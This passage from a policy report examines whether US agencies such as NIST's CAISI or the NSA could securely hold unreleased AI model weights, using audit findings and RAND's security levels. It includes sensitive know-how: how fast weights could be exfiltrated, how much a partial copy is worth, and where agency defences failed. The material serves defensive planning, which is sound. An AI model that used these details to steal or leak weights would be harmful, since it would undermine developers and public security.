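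NIST's buildings have a worse record than its network. They date to the 1950s, and a National Academies study found that its laboratories overwhelmingly fail the department's own standards for acceptable condition. Climate control, plumbing and power are unreliable. According to the inspector general's 2025 challenges report, such problems have reduced researchers' productivity by up to 40 percent and damaged millions of dollars' worth of equipment. In 2020, part of a steam line at the headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland, exploded, which closed the campus for three days. Employees say the pipes are past their useful life and need to be completely replaced. NIST's plan for its buildings depends on Congress funding it for many years.

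Bad power and cooling mostly threaten the availability of data, not its secrecy. But a power failure can also disable cameras and electronic locks, and constant repairs bring outside workers into the buildings. A large AI model needs several powerful processors that run hot while in use, which makes an old laboratory a poor place to keep one. If NIST needs to run a developer's largest model itself, it may well prefer rented cloud servers or another agency's computers to its own campus.

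GAO reported in October 2017 that its agents, working covertly, had gained unauthorized access to various areas of both NIST campuses, in Gaithersburg and in Boulder, Colorado. Responsibility for security was split between the Commerce Department, which oversaw the security staff, and NIST, which managed equipment such as the access control technology. The tests are nine years old and are weak evidence about physical security today, but they are a reason to ask when someone last tested whether an intruder could enter the room where the weights would be.

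The table separates what auditors found at NIST from what a reader can only infer from the rest of the department.

| Subject | Found at NIST | Found elsewhere in the department |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Devices linked to all 38 of its systems | More than half of all assets lacked scan data |
| Patching | One flaw marked as resolved still worked | Bureaus missed about 35% of deadlines for publicly reported flaws |
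| Access control | Auditors with ordinary accounts took over virtual desktops on one system | Protect function at level 2 for three years |
| Detection and response | No published test | Detect function at level 2 for three years; defenders missed most of what testers did in simulated attacks |
| Premises | Unreliable power and cooling; covert entry in 2017 | Not needed |

NIST's file depends on inference most for detection, which is also among the most important subjects for catching a theft. NIST had 38 of the 303 systems that Commerce counted in the 2024 audit, or about one in eight, so its monitoring could be better or worse than the department's score suggests. The other bureaus' failures make it reasonable to assume that NIST would be slow to notice an intruder, but a good result in a recent live test of the server in question should outweigh the department's scores entirely.

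### What CAISI receives

These weaknesses would endanger a developer's weights only if CAISI held a copy, and testing a model doesn't require one. With remote access, testers send questions over the internet to a model running on the developer's servers. The weights stay there, and the government holds only the questions, the answers and the login details. The model can also run in a commercial cloud. If the developer controls the cloud account, the agency is in much the same position as with remote access, but if the agency controls it, the agency is hosting the weights on rented machines. Finally, the developer can copy the weights to the government's own computers, where every weakness in the department's and NIST's audit record bears on their safety.

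NIST announced the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It said they provided access to major new models before and after public release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, says CAISI's voluntary agreements with major developers cover pre-release evaluations for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Neither description mentions a transfer of weights, and remote access would be enough for most such tests. A tester checking whether a model can break into a computer needs to see what the model does and has little use for its weights.

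It is therefore reasonable to assume that CAISI usually tests unreleased models on someone else's computers rather than hosting them itself. The assumption is weak for any particular model, because "access" could describe any of these arrangements. CAISI can also download models whose weights are public. Storing those would give it practice at running models but would not show that it can keep weights secret, because anyone can already download them.

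Remote access has its own risk when the developer supplies a version with reduced safeguards. Testers need such versions because they can't measure a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen if it refuses to answer. Anthropic has described giving CAISI and its British counterpart versions that ranged from fully protected to unprotected. An intruder who stole a tester's login could ask the unprotected version dangerous questions until the developer noticed and canceled the login. The possible damage is smaller than from stolen weights, because the developer can't cancel access to a copy. But the login's security would depend partly on access controls at NIST and Commerce, which have a poor record. CAISI's test results would also be worth stealing if they described weaknesses that the developer had not yet fixed.

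Putting the model in a commercial cloud could move it off NIST's aging campus, but might also put it beyond the reach of auditors. FISMA covers contractor-run systems, but that did not help Commerce's inspector general test the national network for first responders this year. AT&T owns and operates that network on top of its commercial one under a 25-year, $6.5 billion contract. The inspector general began an evaluation in January 2026 and planned hands-on tests, but changed the evaluation's aim in April. According to Commerce OIG's *Oversight Challenges Due to Shared NPSBN Network Architecture* (2026), an alert issued in August, the office could not reach an agreement with AT&T to test the live network independently, or even to review tests by other companies.

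A cloud provider has an understandable reason to resist such tests, which might disrupt its other customers. But the inspector general's alert called for independent oversight of the network, and an agency that rents servers for model weights would need the same oversight. The agency is best placed to get the provider's consent to testing before it signs the contract, when it can still choose another provider.

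Officials can also obstruct auditors. In December 2025, the inspector general closed an investigation into the FirstNet Authority, the Commerce body that oversees AT&T's contract. The investigation confirmed that senior officials had altered and withheld documents that auditors requested, intimidated staff who spoke to them, and retaliated against an employee who cooperated. The authority responded that several of the people involved had left and that it had new leaders. Nothing connects this episode to NIST, but it shows that a clean audit can depend on whether the auditors saw the real documents. An inspector general's investigations are one of the few ways outsiders can learn that documents were altered or withheld.

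CAISI does some of its work with other agencies. In November 2024, NIST announced an interagency taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. Some of these agencies have experts and classified computers that CAISI lacks. If one of them tested a model on its own system, the relevant audits would be that agency's, not Commerce's.

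### The June 2026 order and other possible hosts

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave other agencies a larger part in testing. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA had 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced models. The NSA, a Defense Department intelligence agency that specializes in codes and electronic surveillance, administers the benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

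The order also provides a period for the government to examine a model before its release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) puts this period at up to 30 days and describes the whole framework as voluntary. Ropes & Gray also calls the framework voluntary in form, but it sees the new institutions as a substantial step and refers to "mandatory implications" in the title of its analysis. A developer can apparently still decline to take part, though it may feel pressure to agree.

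CAISI's agreements with developers already covered evaluating models before deployment, which Ropes & Gray seems to overlook when it describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluations. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the order may build on CAISI's work, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. But McDermott does not name Commerce among the three agencies responsible for the benchmarks, so CAISI may advise, run some of the tests or continue separately under its own agreements.

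Classified benchmarks could change where the weights are held. If the test questions are classified, testers can't send them to a model on a developer's ordinary servers. Either the developer or a cloud company has to run the model on a system approved for classified work, or the government has to load the weights onto its own classified network. If only the results are classified, testers could keep using remote access and store the scores securely afterwards. The law firms' accounts don't make clear which applies. The order therefore makes it more plausible that a federal agency will hold a copy of an unreleased model, but doesn't show that any agency does.

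The file should include each agency that might receive such a copy.

| Possible host | Known part in testing | Where to look for its security record |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements to evaluate unreleased models | Commerce's inspector general and GAO |
| NSA | Administers the classified benchmarks | Its own inspector general; most findings are classified |
| Treasury | Shares responsibility for developing the benchmarks | Treasury's inspector general and GAO, including their two audits of payment systems |
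| CISA | Shares responsibility for developing the benchmarks | The Homeland Security inspector general and GAO |
| Energy Department | Member of the interagency taskforce | Its own inspector general; findings on classified systems are mostly secret |

If the benchmarks do require weights on a government system, the NSA seems the most probable host, because it administers the benchmarks and already runs classified networks. Those networks are probably better defended than NIST's, but the public has almost no evidence to check this. Treasury and Commerce look worse partly because their auditors publish much more. An outsider can't compare the three agencies unless someone with a clearance reports on the NSA's system.

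A 30-day access period would also be hard for auditors to catch. The yearly FISMA evaluators might not examine the server, or might do so months before the weights arrived or after testers had deleted them. If an agency held a model for 30 days in the summer of 2026, an audit covering that period might not appear until mid-2027, when the developer would probably have already released and replaced the model. For such a short period, the useful evidence is a test of the particular system shortly before the weights arrive and a record of everyone who used the system while it held them.

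Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as part of a policy that includes protecting American intellectual property from theft. That policy does not itself secure any server. Because the framework is voluntary, however, a developer is well placed to ask which agency's computers will hold its model and to see their latest security test. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the developer can offer remote access instead of handing over the weights.

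## Setting a security baseline for weights held by an agency

Audits show how agencies' defenses fail, but a developer deciding whether to give an agency a copy of its model also needs to know how good those defenses should be. That depends on who might try to steal the weights, since protection that stops an amateur may hardly slow a foreign intelligence service.

### Five levels, defined by the attacker

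The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and proposed five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker the system would probably stop. RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of safeguards that includes some existing federal standards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, reprints the definitions with the size of each attacker's operation.

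| Level | Attacker | Rough upper size of the operation | Federal baseline in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | NIST's rules for contractors that hold CUI |
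| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million | FedRAMP High, the strictest tier for federal cloud services |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 must also meet the benchmarks for SL1 through SL3. SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

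RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper benchmarks are therefore informed judgments, and RAND did not intend any of them as a compliance standard. The budgets also date from 2024. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources, so $10,000 may buy a more dangerous attack than it did then.

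Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later added separate levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, which can leak in a conversation. A host that receives technical documents along with the weights has to protect both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed draft requirements for the top level. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project whose participants include AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

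### How the levels compare with federal baselines

RAND's security levels don't convert neatly into federal impact levels, because an impact level reflects how much harm a compromise would do, not who might attack. An agency can correctly rate a server as moderate and meet every requirement for that rating without considering whether a foreign government wants the files.

An agency that fully met the moderate baseline would probably also meet most of NIST's rules for contractors, which are one item in the SL3 benchmark. The rest of the benchmark is much more specific to weights. For example, even authorized users can't read the files directly and must work through software that makes copying difficult.

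A high-impact system, or a cloud service that meets FedRAMP High, meets one part of the SL4 benchmark. The benchmark also includes hardware that keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, and physical limits on outgoing data. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the necessary isolation, but that a more specialized service might. An agency that rents ordinary cloud servers with a FedRAMP High authorization therefore shouldn't describe them as SL4.

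Classified systems come closest to the top level, SL5. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an early list of controls, starts from Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's standard for cloud services that handle secret information. That standard adds rules for national security systems and classified information to FedRAMP High. Thiergart and colleagues also borrow construction rules from the facilities where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. They have not yet published a detailed comparison of Impact Level 6 and SL5, so a developer can't tell from the draft exactly what a classified cloud would still lack.

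NIST's work on AI controls doesn't yet provide a baseline for a host agency. NIST renamed its control overlay project in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence." *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists model weights among the components to protect and proposes five use cases, including generative models and developers' own security. None specifically covers an agency that stores another organization's unreleased model. The project page has a concept paper and one annotated outline, for predictive AI, but no finished overlay.

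In that outline, NIST (2026) assumes that an organization has already put the moderate baseline in place, but invites other approaches. The audits of Commerce give good reason to question that assumption, and an overlay can't make up for missing baseline controls.

Giving an agency a copy also conflicts with RAND's benchmarks as written. At SL3, no third-party service may access the weights, and at SL4 no third party may. RAND was mainly advising developers about their own systems, though it also considered models that another organization runs on its own premises. A developer that wants to keep its weights at SL4 would have to hold the agency's server to the same standard as its own. Otherwise a thief could steal the weights from the agency instead, a route RAND lists as "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data."

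### How quickly a model could leave

In the test of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defenders took about nine days to notice the intruders. A steady connection of 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) per second could carry about 970 gigabytes in that time.

If the model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, its file is one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. In 2024, RAND described some frontier models as already that large or larger. Nine days would not be quite enough time to copy the whole file.

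But a thief may not need the whole file. RAND recommends assuming that an attacker will copy only four bits of each parameter, because models still work fairly well at that precision. This would halve the file to 500 gigabytes. Many large models also consist of partly separate components, and RAND cautions that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the four-bit copy is 125 gigabytes, which would take about 28 hours to send.

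A cap on outgoing traffic greatly lengthens these times. At SL4, RAND suggests limiting all network traffic out of the protected machines to about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, for instance with cables that can't carry more. At SL3, it suggests a limit of less than 1 percent a year for trusted users who run their own code on the weights, such as 400 kilobytes an hour.

| Outgoing limit | Sent in 9 days | Time for 1 TB | Time for 500 GB | Time for 125 GB |
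|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 972 GB | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |
| 5% of 1 TB per year | 1.2 GB | 20 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 1% of 1 TB per year | 0.25 GB | 100 years | 50 years | 12.5 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 0.09 GB | 285 years | 143 years | 36 years |

Faster detection can't replace the cap. At one gigabit per second, an attacker could copy out the full one-terabyte file in a little over two hours, so a security team that noticed the next morning would be too late. With the 5 percent cap, the same team could take nine days to notice and lose about a thousandth of the file.

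RAND recommends setting the cap as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are, to allow for compression and partial copies. For the assumed model, this lowers a cap of 5 percent a year from 50 gigabytes to 5, so the 125-gigabyte copy would take 25 years to steal. A cap must also cover all users together. In another RAND example, each researcher gets one gigabyte of output a month, and the number of accounts is limited to 50. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes in a year and would have the four-bit copy within ten months.

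Some experts told RAND these caps were incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The objection about legitimate work is weaker for an agency that only tests models. The 50-gigabyte cap allows about 1,600 bytes a second, or very roughly 400 tokens (the word fragments that models produce). Testers who generate more can analyze the answers on the protected machines and send out only the results, much as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. A network cap doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the host also has to control which devices enter the room.

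The testers at BIS sent out only small records, so their test does not prove that a model's weights would leave unnoticed. If each record were one kilobyte, 100,000 of them would total 100 megabytes, one ten-thousandth of the assumed model's size. Only a test with a file as large as the model could show whether the defenders would notice.

### An ordinary department network

The evidence supports a firm rule that agencies should not keep valuable, unreleased weights on ordinary networks. Even SL2 requires an organization to track every device on its network, log all sensitive actions, install security updates on production systems within 21 days and have qualified responders available at all hours. Audits of Commerce found serious weaknesses in its inventory, its repair times and its response to simulated attacks.

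SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer should therefore expect an ordinary department network to stop amateurs and some opportunists, but to fall short of SL3.

The evidence for this expectation is strongest for Commerce, where yearly scores, retests of repairs and live attacks all support it. The evidence is moderately strong for other large civilian departments. Most were at the bottom of the federal logging scale in 2023, and several have had serious problems with passwords or inventories, but few have published results from live tests. The evidence is weak for any single server.

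### A purpose-built unclassified enclave

An enclave is a small group of machines that an agency separates from the rest of its network, with its own rules about who and what can connect. A reasonable baseline for one that holds valuable weights is all of SL3, plus the hardware cap from SL4. In practice, most of the difference from an ordinary network comes from a few requirements:

- The agency rates the enclave as high impact, counting harm to the developer and the public as well as to itself.
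- Testers use the model through a narrow interface and can't open or copy the files. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies, with several people approving each one.
- Staff install critical updates on the servers within seven days or disconnect them. This is stricter than CISA's June directive for many flaws on internal machines.
- Hardware limits the total data leaving the enclave.
- Before the weights arrive, a skilled outside team attacks the enclave with employee credentials and full knowledge of its design.

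The limits on access should be easier for a testing office to meet than for a developer. Some of RAND's experts argued that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or impractical for a company. A government team may need only a dozen people.

There is moderate evidence that an agency could build such an enclave, because most of the measures are established practice and a small system has fewer exceptions to manage. But there is almost no public evidence that any agency has built one for weights, and none of the published audits described here tested one. A developer should therefore require the host to demonstrate SL3 rather than assume that an enclave provides it.

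Configuration mistakes weakened the limits on outside connections at both BIS and NIST. A hardware cap is harder to undo by accident than a software setting, but staff can still connect a new cable that bypasses it.

### A classified facility

For a classified facility, the baseline should be at least SL4. The government has advantages that a private company can't easily match. Thiergart and colleagues designed a private system for vetting employees that would come as close to government clearances as feasible, and left open whether it would be enough for SL5. Agencies can also use encryption equipment that the National Security Agency has certified to a higher standard than the commercial equipment in the draft.

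These advantages are moderate evidence of a stronger design. Evidence of how well any particular facility works is very weak, because auditors publish so little about classified systems. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. A clearance didn't stop insiders such as Robert Hanssen, a spy inside the FBI who, according to RAND, said he did it for money.

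A developer shouldn't assume that a classified facility meets SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that level impossible at the time, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to make it available by 2028 or 2029. Its draft puts the weights in isolated enclaves on a network with no outside connections, and requires two people to be present for work in the protected area. It also calls for AI processors that protect the weights even if an intruder controls the computer around them. According to the draft, current commercial processors don't fully do this. Nevo has proposed a national program to reach SL5 sooner.

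### Why an enclave might be better or worse than its department

A fair objection to judging a federal host by its department's average is that the average covers hundreds of systems, most of which have nothing to do with weights. NIST's device records, for example, were much more complete than the Commerce Department's. Commerce OIG's *Data Quality Challenges and Ineffective Program Management Hinder the Department’s Enterprise Cybersecurity* called the NIST-run monitoring system "relatively secure," although the auditors took over parts of it from inside. It is entirely plausible that a weak department has a good enclave, so the enclave should be tested before it is either rejected or approved.

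Many agencies that score only level 2 on the FISMA scale may never have lost anything important. But a lack of known thefts is weak reassurance when the same agencies are poor at detecting intrusions. RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.

An enclave may also be less secure than its design suggests, because the people who run it may also run the ordinary network, using the same laptops and accounts. An intruder who takes over one of those accounts doesn't need to break through the barrier. Commerce OIG argued in its report on the BIS test that defending against threats inside a network is as crucial as securing its perimeter. An agency can fix much of this with separate accounts and laptops for the enclave, but it needs enough staff to keep them separate, which may be hard at a department as short of technology staff as Commerce.

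Inherited controls create a similar problem, as the missing endpoint detection and response (EDR) at BIS showed. The agency should still keep the useful shared services, but test each one on the enclave itself. An enclave team of a dozen can't watch alerts around the clock, and RAND advises organizations with modest security budgets to rely on established products instead of building their own.

Finally, an agency can complete the paperwork without fixing the system, as Commerce did with some flaws it had marked as closed. Documents are useful for finding problems, but they are weak evidence that none remain.

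The reasons for caution should count for more, because wrongly trusting a host is harder to undo than wrongly distrusting one. A developer that gives weights to an insecure agency can't get them back, but if it withholds them from a secure one, the agency can usually test the model remotely while it gathers better evidence. Storing weights at an agency also adds a second place to attack, even if the agency is as secure as the developer.

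### Questions to ask before handing over a copy

Each question below comes from a failure that auditors have documented. The answers should be about the specific machines that will hold the weights and should be based on recent evidence.

| Question for the host | Documented failure | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the inventory include every machine that can reach the weights? | Commerce had linked devices to only 5 of its 32 high-impact systems | The inventory, checked against an independent scan of the network |
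| Can any person or program log in with only a password? | Auditors cracked 21% of passwords at Interior and guessed 13% at BIS | Failed attempts to log in by every route, and a cracking test on all accounts with access |
| Who can read or copy the files, and who approved each person? | A Treasury bureau gave a user the wrong permissions and kept no account-level record of another user's access | Actual permissions matched to signed approvals, with logs for each named person |
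| Which safeguards come from another office, and do they work here? | BIS wrongly believed the department was providing EDR | A list of inherited controls with a test result for each on these machines |
| How much data can leave in a day by all routes combined? | Testers sent more than 100,000 records out of BIS, which had no DLP tool | The hardware limit, and an attempt to send out a dummy file as large as the weights |
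| Does the limit still work after equipment changes? | A new device at NIST gave users wider internet access than intended | A change record and a repeat test dated after the latest change |
| When did outsiders last attack this system from inside the agency's network? | Commerce's Office of the Secretary missed over 98% of the testers' actions | The testers' full report, including when defenders noticed and what they contained |
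| How quickly can someone patch or disconnect the server, including at night? | Commerce bureaus missed about 35% of repair deadlines | Dates for the last urgent patches and the result of an unannounced drill |
| Who confirms that a repair worked? | Auditors reproduced 20% of the flaws Commerce had closed | A retest by someone outside the repair team on every affected machine |
| Could you show afterwards whether anyone took the weights? | Seventeen of 23 large agencies had ineffective logging, and Commerce staff damaged evidence after a test | An exercise in which investigators trace the copying of a dummy file from logs alone |
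| Where will every copy and backup be, and how will you delete them? | The Internal Revenue Service had an incomplete inventory of systems holding taxpayer data | A search of connected storage, and a deletion check that the developer can observe |
| Can independent auditors test everything, including a contractor's systems? | An inspector general could not get AT&T's agreement to test the first responder network | Written permission in the contract before the transfer |
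| Have auditors found anything they haven't published? | Commerce withheld a finished report on the International Trade Administration | The number of serious findings, and how many the auditors have confirmed as fixed |

A classified host may be unable to give a developer some of this evidence. The developer can ask the agency to let a cleared employee, or an independent expert with a clearance, read the test reports and watch the dummy-file test. If the agency refuses, the developer would be relying entirely on the agency's word.
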